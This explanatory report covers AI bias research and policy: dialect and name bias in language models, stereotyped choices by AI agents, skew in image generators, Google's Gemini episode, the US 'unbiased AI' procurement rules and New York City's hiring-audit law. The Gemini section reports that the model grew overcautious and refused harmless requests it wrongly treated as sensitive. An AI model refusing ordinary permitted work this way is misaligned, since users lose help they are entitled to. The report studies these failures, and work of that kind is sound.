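The same 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by three points on average. An employer that tested its system only by swapping names could therefore conclude that it favoured Black applicants, even though the system marked down anyone who wrote in African American English.

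The largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. A model's "no" to "professional tone" may accurately reflect what American employers conventionally call professional, though Törnberg argues that this convention is a prejudice with no basis in linguistics. The smaller gaps for intelligence and self-discipline are better evidence of prejudice, because the two versions of each text contained the same information about the person.

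Kondapally and colleagues used the same 2,019 paired tweets as Hofmann's team and asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate them from one to five on 12 traits. The models gave the dialect versions worse ratings, and the gap grew when both versions appeared side by side. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened it further. This counts against the idea that safeguards start working once a model recognises that race is involved, at least for dialect. One possible reason is that safety training mostly concerns statements about people, while in this study the label named a way of writing and the models rated tweets.

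These studies used different questions and scales from the 2024 experiment, so they show that the effect persists but not whether it has grown or shrunk. Törnberg's 19 models included GPT-5, which normally reasons before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't appear to remove the effect. The dialect tests cover models released up to 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether the models are reacting to race

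African American English may suggest that the writer is poor, informal or less educated, as well as Black, and a crowd worker's translation of a tweet may lose some of its tone. Hofmann's two sets of tweets gave broadly the same results and partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. Differences in topic can't explain the result for the paired tweets, since both tweets in a pair have the same meaning, and the unpaired tweets are all real, so translation can't explain the result there.

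The researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors. They concluded that a general bias against dialects or departures from standard English could not adequately explain the stereotypes. Eight features of African American English, including "ain't" and the habitual "be", each evoked the stereotypes on its own, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. This is good evidence that the models respond to this dialect in particular. It doesn't separate race from class, and perhaps no experiment fully could, because Americans' stereotypes about the dialect combine the two. Törnberg compared only African American and Standard American English, so his results are more open to this objection.

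The distinction may matter less to the people affected. A screening tool that marks down African American English will burden Black applicants more than white ones, whatever the model has inferred about them. An employer might justify the penalty for a job that involves writing standard English, but could hardly justify it for other jobs.

### Whether forced choices predict behaviour

The models in Hofmann's mock trials had to judge defendants from a tweet alone and could not answer that they had too little evidence. No court would convict someone on that basis. The researchers deliberately left out other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, so the experiment cannot show whether, with a full case file, the effect would shrink to almost nothing or decide the close cases.

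Forcing a choice between two people can also exaggerate a slight preference. If a model assigns a 51% probability to giving Ben a management workshop and Julia a wedding workshop, and always gives its most likely answer, it will make the stereotyped choice every time. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 often made such assignments but was less biased when asked about one person at a time. It nearly always answered yes when asked whether female students should study science.

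Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score went with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. But the model completed both tasks in a single conversation, so it may have just stayed consistent with its first answer. The decision task also closely resembled the word test, which the researchers acknowledge may limit how well the result applies to real use.

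Results are more mixed for open-ended answers. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two small models refused requests written in dialect less often and gave answers that were slightly closer to a reference text but more negative in tone.

### AI agents and everyday tasks

People increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel and make many small choices along the way. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in such choices. They took activities from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each, with two reasonable options. The model then chose between them while playing 20 characters from each racial, gender or political group.

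The researchers found 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently, spanning all 17 of the survey's categories of activity. In 20 scenarios about how to contact someone, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. Only a quarter of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. An agent that made such assumptions about its user might repeatedly telephone or text instead of using official forms, which would leave the user with fewer records to support a later complaint or refund request.

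The figure of 506 doesn't measure how common bias is, because Alexander and colleagues were searching for differences and rewrote a scenario up to three times if it failed to produce one. With four attempts at a 5% significance threshold, up to about 150 of their 804 combinations of activity and type of group could have passed by chance.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max put the groups in the same order in more than 90% of the 306 scenarios the researchers repeated. This agreement may not show that the patterns are general, because all three models played the same characters, whose personalities and preferences a language model had written. If that model had described the non-binary characters as private people, any competent model would have made them choose privacy. The study is therefore better evidence that models stereotype the people they are asked to imagine than that they mistreat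 the people they work for. Deployed agents may have to infer a user's background, and usually know much more about the user's actual preferences.

The researchers also asked 500 American adults which of these differences most deserved investigation. Participants sometimes dismissed a difference because it matched their own stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem frightened of everyone, while another thought it "definitely fits". Human feedback may therefore leave some stereotypes in place, because raters can see a difference between groups and still find it believable.

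## Google's image generator and the United States rule on unbiased AI

Language models can stereotype the people researchers ask them to imagine, and image generators do it more visibly. When someone asks for a picture of "a judge", the generator has to give the judge a sex and a skin colour, even though the request mentions neither.

### How image generators exaggerate stereotypes

An image generator learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet. In the most common design, developers add random noise to the pictures and train the model to remove it, with the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's prompt.

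An AI-generated picture resembles whatever usually appears with the words in the prompt. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites research finding that online pictures are more skewed by sex than the text around them. Generators can add to this skew. Many have a setting, called guidance, that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but vary less. If 80 of every 100 pictures captioned "judge" showed men, a generator that always drew the most typical judge would draw only men.

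In 2023 Bloomberg's journalists measured gender and racial bias in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. They used it to make thousands of pictures of workers in 14 jobs and of people in three categories related to crime. Women were 3% of the judges it drew but 34% of real American judges, according to the AI Incident Database. *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data* adds that women were 7% of the doctors, compared with 39% in reality, and that more than 80% of the pictures of prison inmates fell into the three darkest categories of skin tone. Bloomberg acknowledged that the figures on skin tone are harder to interpret because official statistics record race instead.

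Newer generators still show too many men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial generators with the same 75 requests, each for a person in a different job.

| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by men | 81% | 93% |
| Not associated with either sex | 50% | 68% |
| Mostly done by women | 17% | 23% |

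Contreras, whose company sells the testing software, concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes. They did for jobs mostly done by men, but for jobs mostly done by women, the pictures contained slightly more men than the workforce does, which made them slightly less stereotyped than reality. (The paper's text describes this as fewer men, which contradicts its own averages.) A tendency to draw men explains all three rows better than a tendency to draw stereotypes.

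In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) found the same preference for men in four generations of Stable Diffusion. Of 8,000 pictures covering 20 jobs, 76% showed men. Women are 48% of American scientists but at most 18% of those in the pictures. The share of men rose from 77% in the oldest version to 81% in the third, then fell to 70% in the fourth.

Gupta and Brown's results conflict with Bloomberg's on one job, social worker. Bloomberg found that Stable Diffusion overstated the share of women in the job, while Gupta and Brown found that three of the four versions drew women only 20% to 29% of the time, when the real share is 82%. Differences in the wording of the requests may explain the conflict, since Gupta and Brown found that rewording a request often changed the share of men by ten percentage points or more. The software they used to label the faces may also have made mistakes,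 although it agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures.

### What went wrong with Gemini

Google tried to avoid such results when it gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to make pictures of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and many were angry that it apparently would not show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

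The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* by Raghavan (2024), one of its senior vice presidents. Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. For example, someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

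The first mistake is easy to make because a request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention race, and neither does a request for someone walking a dog. A rule that adds racial variety whenever the user has not specified a race will depict the soldier inaccurately. A generator can avoid this by using historical information to determine that only the second request leaves the person's race open.

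Raghavan did not say how Google did the tuning. Developers can train a model on more varied pictures, or have software add words such as "a Black woman" to a request before the generator receives it. Contreras thinks rewriting requests or filtering results is the most likely reason some commercial generators show nearly equal numbers of men and women.

Google's attempt to reduce one bias produced another, in the view of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024).

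Later generators can overcorrect too. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked five generators for pictures of people in five jobs, first in neutral words and then with an instruction to show diversity. The instruction changed the chief executives drawn by Google's Imagen 4 from all white to none white, and raised the share of women from 50% to 90%. xAI's Grok-2 drew only men as software engineers before the instruction and only women after it. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 responded with a more even racial mix of chief executives (40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white), but all of them were women. Each figure comes from only ten pictures, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but changes from all to none are too large to be chance.

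When nobody asks for diversity, recent generators may show very little. *Neutral Prompts* examined 3,200 pictures that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced when asked for "a person", "someone" and similar. Software classed over 96% of the people as white, and it classed none of the 1,600 people drawn by Google's model as Black or Asian. Google's model drew mostly women (94%), while OpenAI's drew mostly men (71%). Changing the wording of the prompt could reverse the result, as OpenAI's model drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but 28% of the time for "someone". The figures for race are less certain than those for sex because they depend on software guessing race from artificial faces.

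### Three targets for a picture of a judge

Raghavan's explanation covers requests that specify a person's race or a historical setting. It does not address what range of people a generator should show when a request specifies neither. An "unbiased" set of pictures could match the world as it is, show an equal mix, or follow the facts of the request. The table applies each target to three requests for 100 pictures, as if it were the rule for every picture.

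| Request | World as it is | Equal mix | Facts of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American judge | 34 women | 50 women | Any number |
| A female American judge | 34 women | 50 women | 100 women |
| A US Supreme Court justice in 1950 | 34 women | 50 women | 0 women |

No generator can meet any two of these targets for all three requests. The first two targets always differ by 16 women. The third conflicts with both, because all nine justices in 1950 were men and a user who asks for a woman should get one. Gemini produced Black Vikings because it varied people's race even where the historical facts determined it.

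It makes sense to follow the facts where they determine who should appear in a picture, and to choose between the other two targets where they don't. But this makes an overall target harder to reach. If 20 of 100 pictures show the all-male court of 1950, a developer who wants women in half of all the pictures needs women in 50 of the other 80, or 63%. An auditor who looked only at the requests that left sex open would then find a bias towards women.

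Stable Diffusion's 3% share of women was below both the workforce's 34% and an equal mix, so people who disagree about the target can agree that raising it to 34% would have been an improvement. Raising it further, up to 50%, would have brought the pictures closer to an equal mix but further from the workforce.

The choice of target also changes which generator looks best. Amazon's Nova Canvas came closest to an equal mix in Contreras's test, drawing men in 64% of pictures of mostly male jobs and 38% of pictures of mostly female ones. But it was the furthest from matching US labour data, because it made jobs look 59% less divided by sex than they are. Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew about seven percentage points too many men in both kinds of job, which exaggerated the imbalance in mostly male jobs and reduced it in mostly female ones. These errors cancelled out in the average, giving it a score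 of 0.6%, where zero is a match with the workforce.

Even a developer that aims to show "the world as it is" has to define it. Gupta and Brown compared pictures of cleaners with a workforce that is 46% female, but that figure combines janitors, about 29% women, with maids and housekeepers, about 89% women. American figures may also be wrong for a user in another country. A user who asks for one picture gets either a man or a woman, and can't tell from it which target the developer has chosen unless the developer says so or somebody counts many pictures.

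### How the complaint became a purchasing rule

President Trump signed an order on 23 January 2025 that called for AI development "free from ideological bias", according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. A second order, on 23 July, made this a rule for government purchasing. The order's text, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, plainly a reference to Gemini. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

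- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

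Bias here mainly means a political slant, whereas the Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidelines also address discrimination between groups. The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, but it also includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", so a developer's attempt to correct discrimination between groups can count as political bias.

The word "intentionally" also matters. A generator that drew 3% of judges as women because of its training pictures would probably satisfy the neutrality principle, since nobody intended that result. A generator that followed a secret instruction to draw equal numbers of men and women might violate the principle. If the developer published the instruction, the generator could pass, because the order lets vendors comply by disclosing such judgements.

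The rule doesn't fully apply to image generators, even though Gemini's pictures helped inspire it. The order covers models that produce language, and the budget office tells agencies to apply its guidance to image tools only "where practicable".

### What vendors must show

That guidance came on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models, and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Every vendor must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user instructions, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

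For some uses, an agency can also request the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), details of what the model's filters block and of any changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

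The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how this works in a contract. A model must not by default "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for ideological and demographic bias, check every year that the model still complies, and correct problems at its own expense. If the contractor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The demographic tests could detect an accidental skew that the order's neutrality principle would not cover.

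One of the tests, the political equivalent of a name-swap experiment, uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the political side they concern. A tester might ask for a speech supporting a Republican senator's tax plan and then for one supporting a Democrat's, and check whether the model writes one as readily as the other. The test works well for requests like these, where the answers ought to be equivalent, but less well for factual questions. If one of two politicians has a fraud conviction and the other doesn't, accurate descriptions of them will differ. As with unequal base rates in the COMPAS dispute, equal treatment and accuracy can require different results.

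The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had trouble writing the principles into a standard clause. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. The June draft dropped that qualification and required them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the June draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

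The version that took effect on 19 October 2026 is much softer. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective, and have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The government can run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor pays no more than 25% of the order towards removing the model.

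The executive order and the budget office's guidance remain in force, and other agencies still use the original wording. On 20 October the Pentagon sent its purchasing staff templates for applying both principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

### Whether a government can buy neutrality

The best argument for the rule is that a hidden instruction can mislead people who cannot detect it. Most people know what the Vikings looked like, but an official who asks for a summary of unfamiliar research may not spot a slant. One model can also reach many officials. More than three million people have access to the Pentagon's AI platform alone. Like any buyer, the government can ask what it is paying for, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate what companies sell to everyone else (though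 the administration has also challenged Colorado's law on AI discrimination). On this view, the rule is mainly about disclosure, which vendors can provide and agencies can check.

Critics object most to the demand for neutrality. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias, but she says that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (Will, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026). She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company that produced it. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said the GSA's changes showed how "unworkable" the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

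The texts support this objection. The July order calls DEI a destructive ideology and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that make it up. A model that explained the evidence on racial bias in hiring could follow the truth-seeking principle but, in some officials' view, break the neutrality principle. The Energy Department's clause has a similar problem, because the belief that the moon landings were faked is a viewpoint, and a truthful model will disfavour it. Someone has to decide which disagreements are about facts and which are about ideology, and people with different politics will often decide differently.

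The Pentagon faces the same difficulty. In an earlier memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* includes the objection that it is unclear what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) accepts the rule's aim but doubts that the government will enforce it evenly. A coalition that includes her organisation told the budget office that Grok broke the rule, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. In March 2026 agencies were still expanding their use of Grok. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and Grok's developer, xAI, had signed an 18-month contract in September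 2025.

Hickok also objected that the budget office relied on vendors' tests of their own models. The GSA's new clause partly addresses this by allowing the government to run its own tests, but officials still have to decide what counts as a biased answer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks an administration with a political agenda could still use the clause to pressure a vendor. But he considers the final version better than the drafts because it gives officials less they could use for that purpose.

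## New York City's bias audits: what a published audit shows

Federal agencies buying AI can now ask companies for the results of bias tests. New York City had already gone further with hiring software by requiring employers to publish such results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use hiring software to have someone measure certain differences between groups, and to post the figures, whatever they are. When enforcement began, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist" or "is free from racial and gender bias". Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) quote both phrases in *Auditing the Audits* and show that the law requires much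 less.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants or employees up for promotion, if the employer relies on it heavily. Under the city's rules, an employer does so if it considers only the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law applies to screening at any stage, but not to software that searches for people who haven't applied.

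An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor can arrange an audit of its own product, and several employers can rely on the same audit.

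The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

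The law does not forbid any audit result. An employer whose audit shows that its software rejects most women can post the figures and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under it.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants the tool moves forward. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 45%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so it is 1.0 for the men and 0.9 for the women.

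Readers usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule comes from guidelines the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to enforce federal employment discrimination law, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet it.

An impact ratio compares only selection rates, so it does not show whether the tool picked the right people. Accuracy-based measures, such as those in the COMPAS dispute, would require knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

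The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. A tool that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has an impact ratio of 0.92, which meets the four-fifths rule, even though it rejects women five times as often as men. A tool that passes 2% of men and 1.5% of women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the rule, even though the gap is half a percentage point.

Some tools score each applicant and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants in the data. Gerchick and colleagues call the use of the median unrealistic, because employers set their own thresholds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, the selection rate is 4%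 for women and 16% for men, a ratio of 0.25 that the audit would not show.

The city's rules include a sample audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The tool's ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish an audit with those ratios and comply with the law.

Real audits mostly report better figures. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios in the 13 different audit reports collected by Wright's team were above 0.8. They also examined 116 audits, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit can contain many ratios. A full audit has 23 (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two), and the top group in each set always scores 1.0, which leaves 20 that can fall below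 0.8. If each of those had an independent 4% chance of doing so, about 56% of audits would contain at least one.

None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. Under the law's definition, it cannot exceed 1.0, because no group can be selected at a higher rate than the most selected group. But 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1.0, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the standard of comparison.

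### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Auditors can compare only people whose sex and race the employer has recorded, and some applicants don't disclose them. The city forbids auditors to infer the missing details with software. This avoids one source of error, but it means auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation and report only how many there were.

Suppose the tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women also assessed 40 people of unrecorded sex and selected ten of them. The published ratio is still 0.9. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 55 of 140 women, or 39%, and the true ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If 20 were women and 20 were men, with five selected from each group, the true ratio is 0.91.

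A reader of the audit couldn't work out even this much, because the law doesn't require the employer to publish how many of the 40 the tool selected. If all 40 were women, the ratio could be anything from 0.64 (if the tool selected none of them) to 1.21 (if it selected them all).

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, adding all the missing applicants to one group at a time. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of audits, and for most applicants in several. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing this information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so they also assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants. Even then, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

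These figures show that the audits often can't rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, even when every published ratio is above 0.8, but not that the tools were breaking it.

### How a choice of data can flatter a tool

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. An audit can pool records from several employers, who may have been hiring for different jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. In this invented example, a small employer and a large one use the same tool with different thresholds.

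| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 550 of 1,100 | 530 of 1,100 | 0.96 |

The small employer can post the 0.96 ratio on its website, even though its own use of the tool fails the four-fifths rule badly. Pooling can also make a tool look worse than it is. If one employer selects half of its applicants and another selects a tenth, and women mostly apply to the second, the pooled figures will show a large gap even if each employer selects men and women at the same rate.

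Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a posted audit's data came from the employer that posted it. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools made by HireVue, a hiring software company, seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, because the rules allow employers to pool data, but a JetBlue applicant would learn little from the audit about how JetBlue uses the tool.

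If there isn't enough historical data, an auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually come out about equal for every large group, however the tool scores real people. Another auditor's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

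These choices allow what some researchers call discrimination-hacking, in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the best-looking result. The city lets auditors limit historical data to a particular period or region, though its guidance says they should explain why. Suppose a tool's ratio for women was 0.7 last year and 0.9 this year, with the same number of applicants and the same selection rate for men in both years. An audit of last year's data alone would fail the four-fifths rule, but an audit of this year's data alone would pass, as would an audit of both years, which would report 0.8. A reader of a single published figure can't tell whether anyone tried the alternatives first.

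### Groups within groups

The test of the British police's face recognition software found a high error rate for Black women that comparisons by race or by sex alone had obscured. The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose 400 people apply, 100 from each of four groups.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
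| Everyone | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

If Black women and white men were two-thirds as likely to be selected as Black men and white women, an audit that compared men with women and, separately, Black applicants with white ones could still report a ratio of 1.0 for both.

New York's rules address this problem by requiring separate figures for each combination of sex and race. In another of the city's sample audits, the impact ratio is 0.98 for women and 0.85 for Native Americans, but 0.79 for Native American women.

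Combining more characteristics leaves fewer applicants in each group. Two sexes and seven racial categories make 14 groups. Dividing those by disability makes 28, and dividing again by whether the applicant is over 40 makes 56. The city's sample contains 2,571 applicants of known sex and race, so 56 groups would average 46 people each, and many would have far fewer. The law partly avoids this problem by requiring results only for sex and race, so an audit can leave out age, disability and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit they reviewed kept to the required minimum, and they recommend covering more characteristics.

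The sample's ratios are unreliable for small groups. It includes only 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven. One more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. Even if every applicant had the same 48% chance of selection, the tool would select seven or fewer out of 17 people about 38% of the time. The sample also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If only five of them were Native American women, the group's true ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.05, depending on how many of the five the tool selected.

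The city lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, because ratios for such small groups are mostly noise. But the audits often had no ratio for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders or Native Americans, so members of these groups are the least likely to learn from an audit whether a tool puts them at a disadvantage. More years of data would help, provided the tool hasn't changed.

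### What a passed audit guarantees

The law sets no passing score, but some auditors and vendors write as if it did. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed", even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

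If an audit uses historical data, its arithmetic is correct and every ratio is at least 0.8, it shows that, among applicants whose sex and race were known, the tool selected each reported group at a rate at least four-fifths that of the most selected group. For a tool that scores applicants, the audit shows only that each reported group scored above the median at a rate at least four-fifths that of the group that did so most often.

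A published audit doesn't guarantee that the employer posting it gets similar results, or that the tool would do as well on next year's applicants. The supplier may also have changed the tool since the audit. Name-swap experiments have found that small changes in how an employer sets up a model can alter the gaps between groups. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job being filled in 62% of the audits, which makes it hard for applicants to judge whether the results apply to them.

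A good ratio also doesn't guarantee fair treatment within each group. A tool that chose men on merit and women at random could select half of each group, for a ratio of 1.0, while turning away many of the best women. And because the four-fifths rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, neither a passing ratio nor a low one, especially one based on 17 people, settles whether the employer has broken the law.

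### Why silence could not be called a breach

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of that software may not be subject to the law.

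The evidence can't show that nearly every employer was breaking the law, because an employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it has. It might be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. It might also have done the audit, disliked the results and not published them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one.

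The uncertainty comes mostly from the definition of heavy reliance. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, the law covers that employer because the score counts for more than any other factor. If another employer gives the same tool's score 40% but an interview 60%, the law doesn't cover it. Nobody outside the company can see the difference. Employers make this judgement themselves, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge it.

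Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. By Wright's calculation, failing to comply costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring such a lawsuit. This may also be why most published ratios look good, since employers with bad results have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply to them. The 116 audits are therefore not a fair sample of the hiring software used in New York, and may well make it look less biased than it is.

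### Enforcement before and after the comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work. She said it had not received many complaints and would continue an "education-first" approach.

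A small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, and those who tried to complain may not have got through. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in a review covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department.

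The department had also checked what 32 companies had published and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Deciding whether an employer should have published an audit requires inside knowledge, but anyone can compare a published audit with the rules, so the department could have caught many of these. The comptroller found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

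Enforcement may become stricter. In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also got a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

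The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change the rules on bias audits. Stricter enforcement could therefore produce more audits, and more complete ones, but they could still use the median score as the cutoff and rely on other companies' data.

### The case for limited disclosure

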